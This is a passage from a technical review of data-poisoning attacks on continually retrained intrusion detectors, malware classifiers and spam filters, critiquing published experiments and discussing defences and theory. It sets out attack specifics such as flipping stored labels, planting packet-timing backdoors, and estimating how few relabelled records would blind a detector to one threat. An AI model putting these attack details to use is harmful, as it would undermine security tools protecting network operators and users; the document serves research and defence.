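| Method | Benign in stage 1 only: accuracy (macro-F1) | Benign in every stage: accuracy (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
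| Plain sequential training | 0.0052 (0.0014) | 0.7707 (0.3538) |
| EWC | 0.0324 (0.0353) | 0.7702 (0.3486) |
| LwF | 0.0699 (0.1231) | 0.7827 (0.5832) |
| iCaRL | 0.8770 (0.5448) | 0.9469 (0.7238) |
| Balanced replay, 1% buffer | 0.9949 (0.9352) | 0.9980 (0.9643) |
| Balanced replay, 10% buffer | 0.9994 (0.9953) | 0.9989 (0.9960) |
| All data at once | 0.9997 (0.9979) | 0.9955 (0.9795) |

These accuracies depend heavily on the class sizes. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.766, so iCaRL's 0.8770 is less impressive than it looks. A detector that recognised only benign traffic and Hulk would score 0.969 and miss the other six classes. iCaRL stored only 2,000 examples, while the 1% buffer held about 6,800 by the last stage.

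Plain training's accuracy of 0.0052 equals the last stage's share of the test flows (1,181 of 227,723). The model classified those flows correctly and got everything else wrong. With recurring benign traffic, accuracy was 0.7707, almost exactly what the model would score by recognising only benign traffic and the two newest attacks. Its macro-F1 is consistent with labelling nearly all the older attacks as benign. Recurring benign traffic turned a detector that flags almost everything into one that misses about 98% of attack flows but still classifies 77% of all flows correctly. Missing attacks is the more dangerous failure, because operators would notice within minutes that a detector was flagging almost everything.

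Ariffin and colleagues don't report recall for individual attacks, but their averages set limits on it. With the 10% buffer and benign traffic in the first stage only, the eight F1 scores together fall 0.038 short of perfect. Even if one class accounted for the whole shortfall, its recall would be at least 92%. With the 1% buffer, recall on one class could be as low as 32% despite an overall accuracy of 0.9949. Heartbleed may explain part of the F1 shortfall with the 1% buffer, since missing one of its two test flows lowers macro-F1 by about four points.

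Other work supports the ranking of the methods. In *Replay or regret*, Costagliola (2026) compared continual learning methods on CICIDS2017 and a second dataset and found replay the most effective, while EWC often overfitted to recent data. Amalapuram, Channappayya and Tamma's *Augmented Memory Replay-based Continual Learning Approaches for Network Intrusion Detection* had already built on earlier evidence for replay in intrusion detection. Ariffin and colleagues also tried three other network designs, though they did not repeat the attacks on them. With only benign traffic in the first stage, replay scored between 0.948 and 0.966 on all of them, so its advantage does not depend on the transformer.

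### Every stored label wrong

In the first attack, after each stage, the attacker replaces every stored flow's label with another drawn at random from the classes in the buffer.

The "1% budget" is the size of the replay buffer, and the attacker has flipped every label in it. The flipped flows make up about two thirds of the data in the last update with the 1% buffer, 91% with the 5% buffer, and 95% with the 10% buffer.

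| Buffer size | Share of buffer flipped | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean replay | 0% | 0.9995 | 0.9957 |
| 1% | 100% | 0.0053 | 0.2074 |
| 5% | 100% | 0.0052 | 0.2244 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.0052 | 0.2077 |

Unsurprisingly, buffer size made no difference. Benign traffic did not recur in these tests, so no buffer size gave the model a correctly labelled example of any earlier class.

The accuracy of 0.0053 is nearly identical to the 0.0052 from plain training without replay, but the two models failed differently. Ariffin and colleagues write that the poisoned model classifies almost everything as a single class. That can't be right, because such a model would have a nonzero F1 on at most one of the eight classes, which would limit its macro-F1 to 0.125. Its actual macro-F1 is 0.2074, so the F1 scores for the eight classes add up to 1.66. The simplest explanation is a score of almost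 1 on SSH-Patator and 0.67 on Heartbleed. With the 5% buffer the total is 1.80, which fits scores of 1 and 0.8, and a single extra false alarm for Heartbleed would account for the difference.

So the poisoned detector probably learned the newest attacks well and could tell them apart from older traffic, but gave the older traffic the wrong old labels. Plain training instead put the older traffic in the newest classes. The poisoned detector's probable success on the newest attacks also casts doubt on the paper's claim that it could no longer fit even the current stage. The claim rests on intransigence, which here is only the difference in overall accuracy between the poisoned detector and a model trained on all the data at once.

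For an operator, both failures mean false alarms on practically all benign traffic. It is unclear how many old attacks would still trigger an alarm, because "benign" was one of the false labels they could receive. The model trained on flipped labels may be easier to repair, since the stored features are intact and an operator with a clean copy of the labels could restore them and retrain. Ariffin and colleagues did not test this repair.

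### How many labels would be enough?

No experiment in the paper flips only part of the buffer, but a simple calculation gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose the buffer holds k classes and the attacker flips a fraction q of the labels in each, choosing among the other k − 1 labels at random. Among the stored examples of a class, the correct label then has a share of 1 − q and each wrong label a share of q/(k − 1). The correct label remains the most common as long as

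q < (k − 1)/k

Before the last stage the buffer holds six classes, so a model that learned the most common label for each class would withstand random flipping of up to 83% of the labels. The experiment's 100% flip rate exceeds that limit. The limit is lower in the earlier updates, at 50% with two classes and 75% with four. Real models can also fail at lower flip rates, especially if they memorise individual wrong labels.

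An attacker who wants the detector to lose one particular threat could alter fewer records. By the same reasoning, relabeling slightly more than half of the stored GoldenEye examples as "benign" would be enough. In the 1% buffer, that is about 32 records out of some 6,800. Even if the detector missed every GoldenEye flow, overall accuracy would fall by less than one point, because GoldenEye makes up only 0.9% of the test set. This attack would be harder to notice than the one Ariffin and colleagues ran, and more relevant to the loss of known threats, but nobody appears to have tested it on an intrusion detector.

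The result might also change if benign traffic recurred at every update. The new, correctly labelled benign flows would compete with the flipped ones, which might prevent the flood of false alarms. The detector would still see only flipped examples of the older attacks.

### A mark made of packet timing

In the second attack, the attacker overwrites timing features in some stored flows and sets their labels to benign. The model learns to treat this timing pattern as a sign of harmless traffic. The attacker can later give real attacks the same pattern by pacing their packets. (The section on backdoors discusses how long such a rule survives clean updates, but here the attacker renewed it after every stage.)

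Overall accuracy was 0.9992 with a buffer size of 1%, 0.9982 with 5% and 0.9776 with 10%. Ariffin and colleagues do not state what fraction of the buffer carried the mark.

At each stage, they chose one attack class at random and measured how many of its marked flows the detector classified as benign. The paper states only the 20 marked flows in the first cell below, and the other counts are inferred from the class sizes.

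| Buffer size | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | GoldenEye, 150% (20 flows) | slowloris, 100% (11) | GoldenEye, 220% (20) |
| 5% | Slowhttptest, 100% (55) | GoldenEye, 95.1% (102) | GoldenEye, 199% (102) |
| 10% | Slowhttptest, 96.4% (110) | GoldenEye, 95.6% (205) | Hulk, 100% (4,621) |

A success rate can't exceed 100%. Ariffin and colleagues counted how many more flows of the class the poisoned model misclassified than the clean one did, and divided by the number of newly marked flows, rather than following each marked flow individually. Ordinary differences between two models can inflate this figure when only 20 flows carry the mark. When they chose GoldenEye a second time, the test set still contained the flows they had marked earlier, which the divisor left out. That leaves six usable results out of nine, all between 95 and 100%. These are still indirect estimates,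 and only the Hulk result involves thousands of marked flows.

The reported accuracy has a similar problem. It seems to include the marked flows, although Ariffin and colleagues present it as evidence that ordinary traffic is unaffected. Subtracting the share of marked flows in the test set from the clean model's accuracy of 0.9995 gives 0.9993, 0.9984 and 0.9778 for the three buffer sizes, within 0.0002 of the published figures. The 4,621 marked Hulk flows would then account for almost all of the fall to 0.9776. The backdoor would have had almost no effect on accuracy for the remaining flows, which would make it even harder to notice than the paper suggests.

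The paper instead attributes the accompanying fall in macro-F1 to damaged benign examples. But with the 1% buffer, the backdoored detector scored higher on both measures than the clean detector with a buffer of the same size in the main results. All the runs used the same random seed, so small differences between them show little about the attack.

A more important gap is that the clean detector was not tested on marked attacks. Changing the timing of a flood may make it look harmless even without a backdoor. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a detector with a backdoor in a different feature, changing only the variation in the gaps between forward packets made about 80% of attack flows pass as benign. The rates of 95 to 100% may therefore overstate what the poisoning added, though the Hulk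 result would be hard to explain by noise.

### Editing the store or sending traffic

Write access to the buffer is a strong assumption. An outsider can send whatever traffic they like, but the operator decides how to label it and which flows to keep. If the buffer stores a random 1% of flows, an outsider would have to send about 5,000 flows to get 50 stored. Someone who can edit the buffer has already broken into the training system, or into the labelling process that feeds it, and might also be able to replace the model or alter the training code.

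The experiments also do not test whether corrupting the buffer once is enough to affect every later update, because in both cases the attacker poisoned the rebuilt buffer again after each stage.

The backdoor might not need this access, but the paper's account is inconsistent. It describes the attacker setting labels to benign, which would be unnecessary for flows that were already benign, but it also describes overwriting the timing of benign examples and cites a clean-label method. If benign flows with altered timing are enough, an outsider could send harmless traffic with that timing and let the operator label it correctly. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) examines a clean-label attack on an intrusion detector during retraining, which is closer to this situation.

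Ariffin and colleagues changed only the stored features, and producing the mark in live traffic is harder. The mean, minimum and maximum gaps between packets must be consistent with each other, and the gaps in the reverse direction depend partly on the victim's server. Wider gaps also lengthen the flow and lower the packet rate. The detector may use both as features, and a lower rate could weaken a flood. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) describes a clean-label attack that alters the packets themselves, which is a more realistic test of what an attacker can send.

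### One benchmark, with known faults

All the poisoning results come from a single dataset. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, by Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, documents serious errors in it. The program that divided the traffic into flows treated a connection as over as soon as one side signalled that it had finished sending. The leftover packets became separate flows, which make up 25.9% of the dataset and carry no useful information about the attack whose label they inherit. To correct this and other faults, Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic records.

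They also found that the Hulk attack did not work, because the tool asked the server to close the connections it was supposed to keep open. Hulk accounts for 87% of the attack flows in the test set that Ariffin and colleagues used, and is their only large sample for the backdoor.

The high scores without an attacker may partly reflect such regularities. Engelen and colleagues warn that each attack may have come from a tool with one fixed configuration. If so, recognising it in the test set is much easier than recognising a variant. These faults don't explain the collapse after label flipping, because the same model classified the same test set almost perfectly with correct labels. But they make it unclear whether either effect would be as large on a live network. Ariffin and colleagues acknowledge the mislabelled flows and say that testing on other datasets is the most important next step.

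### Other poisoned intrusion detectors

Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, poisoned detectors that update with every new record. They tested five methods based on decision trees, none with a replay buffer, on traffic from internet-connected devices. Flipping 40% of the training labels cut accuracy from 0.898 to 0.191 with one method and from 0.936 to 0.286 with another. The data appear to have only two classes, so most labels were still correct. If the figures are right, these methods failed at a poisoning rate below the limit calculated above.

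The unpoisoned results are a poor baseline, however. Three of the five methods had an accuracy of 0.942 and a precision of 0.888, the same scores a model would get by giving every record the more common label. These methods had apparently not learned to detect the rarer class, so the attack had little to damage.

The defence also gave odd results. Nwokoye and colleagues added examples made with the same attack to each batch, hoping the model would learn to resist it. Without any poisoning, this reduced one method's accuracy from 0.936 to 0.112. When the attacker had flipped every label, the same method with the defence reached 0.906. With only two classes, flipping a wrong label again restores the correct one, which may explain why the defence worked best when every label had been flipped.

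Spelter and colleagues studied a detector trained only once. They report effective backdoors after poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, with timing features working much more reliably as triggers than packet rates. This supports the choice of mark by Ariffin and colleagues, but the result comes from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a successor dataset in which Engelen and colleagues found the same leftover flows. Mohammadian, Lashkari and Ghorbani (2023), in *Evaluating Label Flipping Attack in Deep Learning-Based NIDS*, varied the share of flipped labels from 10 to 70% on two datasets. Testing a similar range of poisoning rates in a replay buffer would fill the main gap in the 2026 experiment.

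### Protecting the stored examples

Ariffin and colleagues did not test any defences. They recommend protecting the integrity of the replay buffer, looking for anomalies in it, and periodically rechecking its labels and features.

A cryptographic hash of each record, taken when the record enters the buffer and stored elsewhere, would reveal any later edit to a label or timing value. It would not detect a record that was already false on arrival, or an attacker who leaves the records alone and changes which of them the model rehearses, as in *Amnesia*. Costagliola notes that stored network data take up little space, so an operator could also keep a second, read-only copy of the buffer.

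If every label in the buffer has been flipped, comparing the stored labels with the last trusted detector's predictions, as suggested earlier for incoming samples, should reveal it immediately. The predictions of a detector that is right on 99% of flows would differ from nearly every stored label, so checking ten records would be enough. The same check would also find marked attack flows labelled "benign", unless the trusted version already had the backdoor or the mark alone made it misclassify them. It would miss marked flows that really were benign.

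Spelter and colleagues offer another way to find backdoors in timing features. They train a second detector to imitate the first on a small trusted set, change one feature at a time in both, and look for features to which the two respond differently. When they poisoned the flow duration, it ranked first by a wide margin. When they poisoned the total gap between backward packets, it ranked second, just behind the backward packet rate. The method has not been tested on a backdoor mark spread over many timing features in a replay buffer.

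It is also useful to compare each proposed update with the version in service before release. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) addresses how to do this for intrusion detectors. Any reasonable comparison would stop the detector trained on flipped labels. It would catch the quieter attack on GoldenEye only if it reported recall for each class, and the backdoor only if the test data included marked attacks.

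Operators could also do without a buffer. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) proposes a detector that adapts without replaying old traffic, partly by freezing selected parameters. An attacker would then have no buffer to poison but could still poison the incoming traffic. Operators would also lose the method that retained knowledge of old attacks best in the tests by Ariffin and colleagues, where a clean 1% buffer raised accuracy from 0.0052 to 0.9949.

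## Malware detectors and spam filters retrained on incoming samples

To poison the intrusion detector in the previous section, an attacker has to get into its replay buffer. Malware detectors and spam filters are easier to reach because much of their training data comes from the public. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues describe the crowdsourced feeds used to train many malware classifiers as a natural place to inject poisoned samples. VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with many companies' antivirus engines, receives more than a million new files a day.

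### How a file gets its label

Submitting a file is easy, but many attacks also need the file to get the wrong label. Files are commonly labelled using the verdicts of VirusTotal's nearly 70 engines, which often disagree. Researchers resolve disagreements by trusting one reputable engine or by counting votes, according to *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021). For example, in *MADAR* (2025), Rahman, Coull and colleagues selected malware for an Android dataset by requiring at least four engines to flag it. When labels depend on votes, malware that too few engines recognise can enter the training data as benign without anyone tampering with a label.

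Waiting before labeling new files helps, because antivirus engines catch up with new malware and change their verdicts. But *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification* (Rahman, Wright and Coull, 2022) notes that vendors often need weeks to agree on a new variant. Human analysts can't check every file either. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) puts one analyst's capacity at about 80 files a day. Some detectors therefore label new files themselves and train on those labels, so a mistake in one update becomes training data for the next.

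*SEED* keeps new samples out of the replay buffer for a fixed period so that their labels can settle. This should stop a short-lived labelling error from being rehearsed for months, but it doesn't help with malware that the labellers still haven't recognised when the period ends.

### What detectors forget without an attacker

Once the files have labels, the operator can retrain on the whole archive or continue training on the new files alone. Training on the new files alone helps an attacker because, as in the label-flipping experiments on images, the update contains fewer correctly labelled samples of family A to counteract the mislabelled ones.

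Full retraining takes a lot of computation because an archive can grow to more than a billion files. In 2022, Rahman and colleagues compared it with plain sequential updates and 11 continual learning methods, mainly on EMBER, a collection of features extracted from a million Windows programs. A newer paper, *FreeMOCA*, uses EMBER and Android malware to test a method that blends the old and new parameters after each update. Layers that changed a lot keep more of their old values.

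The table gives accuracy averaged over the whole sequence of updates.

| Test | Sequential updates | Full retraining | Best continual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: Windows, malicious or benign, monthly updates | 93.1% | 95.9% | 93.4% |
| 2022: Windows, 100 families | 26.6% | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| 2022: Android, 18 families | 45.3% | 99.0% | 96.2% |
| 2026: Windows, 100 families | 22.9% | 88.5% | 66.3% |
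| 2026: Android, 100 families | 26.5% | 86.1% | 66.1% |

The very low figures are for naming a malware family, not for detecting malware. The family tests contain no benign files, because in practice a separate detector first decides whether a file is malicious.

Forgetting was much milder in the monthly test, which is closer to the detector's actual task. This may be partly because old malware families keep reappearing. Emotet, for instance, appeared in 11 of the 12 months. Turnover was still high, with only 551 of January's 913 families present in February.

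Small differences in accuracy can also hide large losses in malware detection. In an Android test with yearly updates, Rahman and colleagues (2025) report 94.4% accuracy for sequential updates and 97.3% for full retraining. Only about a tenth of the files were malware, so if all the extra errors were missed threats, the 2.9-point gap would equal more than a quarter of the malware.

An attacker can exploit this kind of forgetting without poisoning the training data, by reusing old malware or a slightly modified version of it. Rahman and colleagues call this a retrograde malware attack.

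Replaying part of the archive reduced forgetting. In the 2022 experiments, adding a random 1% of the old data to each monthly update raised average accuracy from 93.0% to 93.9%. Adding 20% raised it to 95.0% and took about half as much training effort as full retraining, which reached 96.4% in that comparison.

*MADAR* chooses the replayed files more carefully. For each large family, half are typical samples and half are outliers picked by an isolation forest. With 20,000 replayed files, it reached 85.8% on the 100 Windows families, far above the 66.3% reported in *FreeMOCA*. *FreeMOCA* is meant for operators who keep no old files, and it leaves *MADAR* out of its comparison.

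The preference for outliers could also help an attacker. *MADAR* treats 10% of a family's samples as outliers but gives them half of the replay places, so each outlier is nine times as likely to be replayed as a typical sample. A file that an attacker mislabeled as belonging to the family might look like an outlier, and would then be replayed more often than the family's typical samples.

Low forgetting does not guarantee good detection. On the Windows families, *FreeMOCA* had a backward transfer of only −0.006, yet its accuracy was 22 points below that of full retraining. A version that moved most parameters only a tenth of the way towards their new values still scored 51.1%. Much of that score probably comes from the 50 families the model learned before any update.

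Most of these experiments used neural networks, but many malware detectors use decision trees. *FDM* (2026) reports that tree-based models forgot more than neural networks when each update added one malware family. That test used a small dataset of programs converted to greyscale images, so it is weak evidence about detectors that work on ordinary file features.

### Malware labelled as benign

*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) tests what happens when poisoned files enter a detector's training set. The detector scores each file by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The operator retrains it on both the old data and the new files, so it sees all the old malware again. If it then gets worse at detecting that malware, this is not catastrophic forgetting in the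 strict sense.

The attacker can't see the detector or its private training data, but knows roughly which features the detector uses and trains a substitute on public data. The attacker then adds material from benign programs to working malware without changing what the malware does. Dolejš and colleagues tried five versions of this alteration, from light to heavy.

Performance stayed stable when the poisoned files entered the training set correctly labeled as malicious, though the paper gives no figures for this case. The results below are for poisoned files labeled as benign.

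| | Before poisoning | Lightest alteration | Four heavier alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share | 0% | 2.85% | 5.24–6.73% |
| Recall | 0.9472 | 0.8603 | 0.9296–0.9348 |
| False-positive rate | 0.0320 | 0.0092 | 0.0192–0.0212 |
| Threshold | 0.5970 | 0.7943 | 0.6737–0.7012 |
| ROC AUC | 0.9922 | 0.9918 | 0.9922–0.9927 |

The paper does not specify what the poisoned share is a share of. If it is a share of the whole training set, and half of the clean files are benign, then at the lightest alteration, poisoned files made up about 5.5% of the files labelled benign.

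The experiment covered a single retraining step on a reduced dataset of 12,500 files. The stated 20% test share would be 2,500 files in total, but the published rates fit a test set of about 2,500 files of each class, so 12,500 may be the count per class. With a test set of that size, missed malicious files rose from about 130 to 350, and false alarms fell from 80 to 23.

The lightest alteration did the most damage with the fewest files. It also barely disguised them, since the substitute's classification changed for only 2.9% of the malware. The detector received something close to ordinary malware with the wrong label, so this result is stronger evidence about label flipping than about clever changes to files.

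### A moved threshold

The detector missed more malware but raised fewer false alarms, as it would if it had only become less likely to flag files. The rise in the threshold from 0.5970 to 0.7943 fits this explanation. A detector that had become worse at telling malware from benign files would usually make more errors of both kinds.

The ROC AUC also supports this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. It fell from 0.9922 to 0.9918, which means only four more pairs in every 10,000 were in the wrong order. The detector still ranked malicious files above benign ones almost as well as before, but more malicious files now scored below the threshold.

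Dolejš and colleagues do not explain why the threshold rose, but a possible reason is that they set it to give a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Suppose an operator sets the threshold using 1,000 files labelled benign, 55 of which are really malware. Only five files may score above the threshold, so if the detector still gives the 55 high scores, the threshold has to rise until at least 50 of them are below it. Much other malware then falls below it too.

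This would also explain why the heavier alterations did less harm. Files with a lot of benign material probably get lower scores, so they raise the threshold less even when there are more of them. Dolejš and colleagues suggest a different reason, that lightly altered files lie closer to the detector's original decision boundary. The two explanations call for different fixes. If the threshold is at fault, resetting it using a small set of trusted benign files should restore most of the lost recall without retraining, but Dolejš and colleagues did not try this.

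The AUC is inconclusive because it averages recall over all false-positive rates, while operators care about very low ones. Losing four points of recall at every false-positive rate below 1% would lower the AUC by only 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004, exactly the fall observed here, so this small fall could still reflect a real loss of ranking ability. Testing this would require comparing recall before and after poisoning at the same false-positive rate.

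The published figures also combine all malware families. A higher threshold most affects families that scored only just above the old one, so the detector could miss one family completely while its detection of others barely changes.

### Filtering files before training

Dolejš and colleagues also tested a filter made of three models, which adds a file to the training set only if all three agree on its label. One model uses the file's distribution of bytes, another uses the text and library names in the file, and the third uses the file's structure.

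The filter caught 95.6% of the most heavily altered files and kept 84.5% of the clean data. The structural model provided almost all the protection, catching 94.2% of the altered files on its own. The byte model caught 25.0% and the content model 18.4%. The byte model also wrongly flagged 17.6% of benign files in a separate test, so it probably caused much of the loss of clean data. An operator might do better without the byte model, at least against this alteration.

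However, the lightest alteration did more damage than the heaviest. It reduced recall to 0.8603, while the heaviest reduced it to 0.9312. Dolejš and colleagues give no capture rate for the lightest alteration, remarking only that changes of this type are easy for the structural model to detect. They also don't report how the detector performs after retraining on filtered data. The 95.6% therefore doesn't show how much of the damage the filter would prevent.

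If the operator discards the lost 15.5% of clean files, the detector may not learn from unusual new programs. If analysts review those files instead, a feed of a million files a day would produce about 155,000 reviews a day, which would take more than 1,900 analysts at 80 files each per day.

The files that get through are also the most harmful, because all three models have classified them as benign and they enter the training set with the false label the attacker wanted. An attacker who knows that 4.4% get through can try to compensate by submitting about 23 times as many files, but this would be much easier to notice, particularly if they came from a few accounts.

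### Aiming at one kind of malware

Dolejš and colleagues measured damage to malware detection as a whole. An attacker who wants to protect one malware family would prefer to leave the rest of the detector's performance intact. Sasaki, Hidano and colleagues pursued this aim in *On Embedding Backdoor in Malware Detectors Using Machine Learning* (2019). Their detector learns to pass the chosen malware unmodified, so despite the word "backdoor" in the title, the attacker doesn't add a mark to files at test time.

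*Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) summarises an attack in which the attacker selects the malware to protect, solves an optimisation problem to find suitable poison, and adds it to the training data. The detector was a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of a file's features and converts it into a probability. At a contamination rate of 15%, the detector missed more than 80% of the selected malware, with no significant effect on other files.

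*Stronger Targeted Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Detection* (Narisada et al., 2020) describes the attack's side effects less favourably. It reports that the attack had a success rate of 85% with 15% poisoning points and raised error on other data by at most 10%. If that means ten percentage points, an ordinary accuracy test could reveal the attack. The paper's own algorithm achieved 91% with the same amount of poison and computed it about 1,000 times faster. Narisada and colleagues also designed a version to evade defences that clean the training data.

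This comes closer than the experiment by Dolejš and colleagues to making a detector lose a known threat, but it is not yet a realistic attack on a modern system. The 15% appears to be relative to the size of the training set, so an attacker would need about 150 million poisoned files for an archive of a billion. If the operator trains only on the latest million files, the attacker would need just 150,000, though nobody has shown that the same percentage would work there.

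Another difficulty is that the attack calculates feature values, which may not correspond to any working program. Dolejš and colleagues avoided this problem by altering real files.

### Users who report spam as legitimate

Spam filters let outsiders supply labels as well as data. When a user marks a message as "not spam", the filter can treat that as a training label, and a spammer with an email account can submit labels the same way.

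In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, useless. They also found a targeted attack that kept a victim from receiving particular messages. Both attacks make the filter block legitimate mail, whereas spammers who want their own mail delivered need it to let spam through.

In *Attacks against machine learning*, a first-hand account, Bursztein (2018) writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages in Gmail as not spam. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

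Bursztein's account is good evidence that attackers try to poison deployed systems, which the laboratory experiments can't show. It does not establish that they succeeded, because Bursztein does not report how many training labels were false, whether any reached the filter's training data, or whether the filter began to let through spam it used to catch.

Bursztein first recommends keeping a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying much of the training data. The operator can cap the number of examples from each user, or give less weight to each additional report from the same user. This makes an attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. He notes that limits on use of a service have created a busy black market in accounts and internet addresses, and an attacker could buy enough of them to stay below the cap.

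He also recommends comparing each new classifier with the previous one before release, for example by running both on the same live traffic while only the old one makes decisions. A gradual attack could keep the difference between consecutive versions small, so the operator should also compare the new classifier with a much older version.

### Stored tests, rollback and signatures

Bursztein's third recommendation is a "golden dataset", a curated set of attacks and normal content that every new classifier must handle correctly before release. For a malware detector, this would be a stored test set of known threats. It would reveal a drop in recall like the one of nearly nine points in the experiment by Dolejš and colleagues. If the operator also recorded the detector's scores, they could see whether the missed threats had merely fallen below the threshold.

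As with backward transfer, an average can hide a targeted loss, so the test should report recall for each family. The 2018 EMBER malware comes from about 2,900 families, and a detector that missed every sample from one of them would lose only 0.03 percentage points of average recall across families.

A test with ten samples per family would need 29,000 files, which is manageable. If recall on one family fell to 50%, the chance that the detector would still catch all ten samples is about one in 1,000. But a healthy detector with 95% recall would also miss at least one sample from each of about 1,160 families by chance. To find new losses among these, the operator should look for files that the previous version caught and the new one misses.

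A test can only find losses among the threats it contains. Rahman and colleagues found in 2025 that large families split into several groups with quite different features, so results on ten samples from one group are weak evidence of how the detector handles the others. A test also can't reveal a backdoor if none of its files contain the trigger. The test's labels need checking from time to time, especially if they came from the same engines that label the training data.

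If a test fails, the quickest response is usually to roll back to an earlier version of the detector. Bursztein recommends having controls ready to delay or halt processing while engineers debug a classifier, which would give an operator time to roll back. None of the malware experiments above tested rollback, so the case for it here comes from general engineering practice.

Rollback can discard many legitimate updates. The AV-TEST Institute, which tests antivirus products, registers about 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day, so a version from a week ago would lack training on about three million of them. The operator also has to remove the mislabelled files from the archive, or the next full retraining will bring the fault back. Rollback doesn't help until someone notices the loss, and by then every saved version may have the same fault.

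Traditional antivirus programs compare each file with a database of signatures, which are stored patterns that identify known malware. Retraining the model does not change this database. If the model forgets family A, the signatures can still catch the samples of A that analysts collected years ago, so they are a good defence against someone who reuses old malware unchanged.

Ling and colleagues stress that signatures recognise only malware that someone has already collected and confirmed. A modified version of A may not match any signature, depending on which part of the file the signature covers. A fingerprint of the entire file, the strictest kind of signature, fails after any change, including the lightest alteration in the experiment by Dolejš and colleagues.

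Running signatures alongside the model can also warn the operator of forgetting. If a file matches a signature for A but the model classifies it as benign, the model has missed a known threat. A rise in such misses after an update would be a reason to investigate. This check works only for malware that is still circulating, so if a family has disappeared for a year, the model could forget it without triggering a warning.

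## How much repeated poisoning a continual learner can withstand

Most of the experiments above end after five or ten tasks, but a detector in service may go through hundreds of updates, and an attacker may poison some of them. Yiting Hu and Lingjie Duan analyze this repeated poisoning mathematically in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They find that how much a learner can withstand depends on how many updates the attacker reaches, how large the attacker's changes are, and whether those changes all push the model in the same direction.

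### The update rule and the attacker's budget

Hu and Duan analyse regularisation-based methods in a general form. At task t, the operator chooses new parameters w to minimise

L_t(w) + ½ (w − w_{t−1})ᵀ H_t (w − w_{t−1})

L_t is the average loss on the new task, and w_{t−1} is the model before the update. The matrix H_t sets how strongly the penalty resists change in each direction, and the operator can choose a new one for every task. An infinitely large H_t keeps the model unchanged, which is equivalent to rejecting the update.

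The attacker, who knows the current model and data, can poison K of the T tasks, and a budget M caps the expected squared size of the changes to each one. Hu and Duan sort attacks in three ways:

- An attack is frequent if K grows in proportion to T, e.g. one update in ten, and infrequent if K stays finite.
- It is unbounded if M grows at least as fast as T, and bounded if M grows more slowly. (A "bounded" budget can therefore still grow.)
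- It is shifted if the changes have a non-zero average, which pushes the model in a consistent direction. Non-shifted changes average out to zero, like noise, although the attacker still chooses where to put them.

They measure success by excess risk, which is how far the model's loss exceeds the lowest loss any single model could achieve over all the tasks. A defence works if this excess shrinks to zero as the number of tasks grows.

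| Poisoned tasks | Budget per task | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee that the error shrinks to zero |
| Fixed share | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee |
| Finite number | Unbounded | Either | Error shrinks to zero with a check on consecutive updates |
| Fixed share | Bounded | Non-shifted | Error shrinks to zero, and faster with a suitable penalty |

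### An example with one parameter

A model with a single parameter w shows where these results come from, though the example is an illustration and not the proof. Suppose that the best value of w is 0 on clean data and 1 on poisoned data. Write m for the best value on the current task. Each update minimises

(w − m)²/2 + h (w − w_{t−1})²/2

and the solution is

w_t = (m + h w_{t−1}) / (1 + h)

With h = 9, the new task gets a weight of one tenth and the old model gets the rest. If the attacker poisons every update, w rises from 0 to 0.10 after one update and 0.65 after ten. If the attacker then stops, ten clean updates bring w down to 0.23. A fixed penalty slows both the poisoning and the recovery. The model also never settles completely, because the latest task, including its random noise, always has a weight of one tenth.

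An operator who expects every task to have the same best answer can do better by raising h over time. With h = t − 1, w is the running mean of all the tasks so far, and the noise averages out. (Hu and Duan use a penalty that reduces to roughly this in one dimension. They cite an earlier proof that it minimises an upper bound on the error when nobody is attacking.)

If the attacker poisons 10% of the tasks, the running mean has a bias of 0.10, however long training runs. If the attacker poisons ten tasks and then stops, the bias is 0.10 after 100 tasks but 0.01 after 1,000. The two cases are identical after 100 tasks. Whether the attacks are "frequent" or "infrequent" in Hu and Duan's sense depends on what the attacker does next, so an operator can't tell from the record of past attacks.

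Changing h doesn't remove the problem. Once the starting value has faded, w is a weighted average of the values of m, and h only determines how the weights are distributed among the tasks. The attacker's share sets the limit, as in the earlier centroid calculation.

The harm from noise with an average of zero depends on whether the attack is bounded, whereas a constant shift does lasting harm even on a small budget. If the attacker adds noise with variance M to every task, the running mean after T tasks has a variance of M/T. With M fixed at 100, this variance is 1 after 100 tasks and 0.1 after 1,000. If M grows in proportion to T, the variance never falls.

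### What the impossibility result rules out

Hu and Duan prove their negative result with a one-parameter case much like this one, in which the attacker shifts every task by the same amount Δ. If the penalty is so strong that part of the model's initial error never disappears, the method fails even without an attacker. Otherwise, the initial error fades and the model converges to a value that is wrong by Δ.

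According to the theorem, "there exist problem instances" in which no method of the form above can guarantee convergence. One such instance is enough to rule out a general guarantee, but the counterexample is extreme. The attacker shifts every task equally, so the data look exactly like clean data with a different right answer. Nothing in the data stream could reveal the attack, though a small trusted test set from outside the stream could do so immediately.

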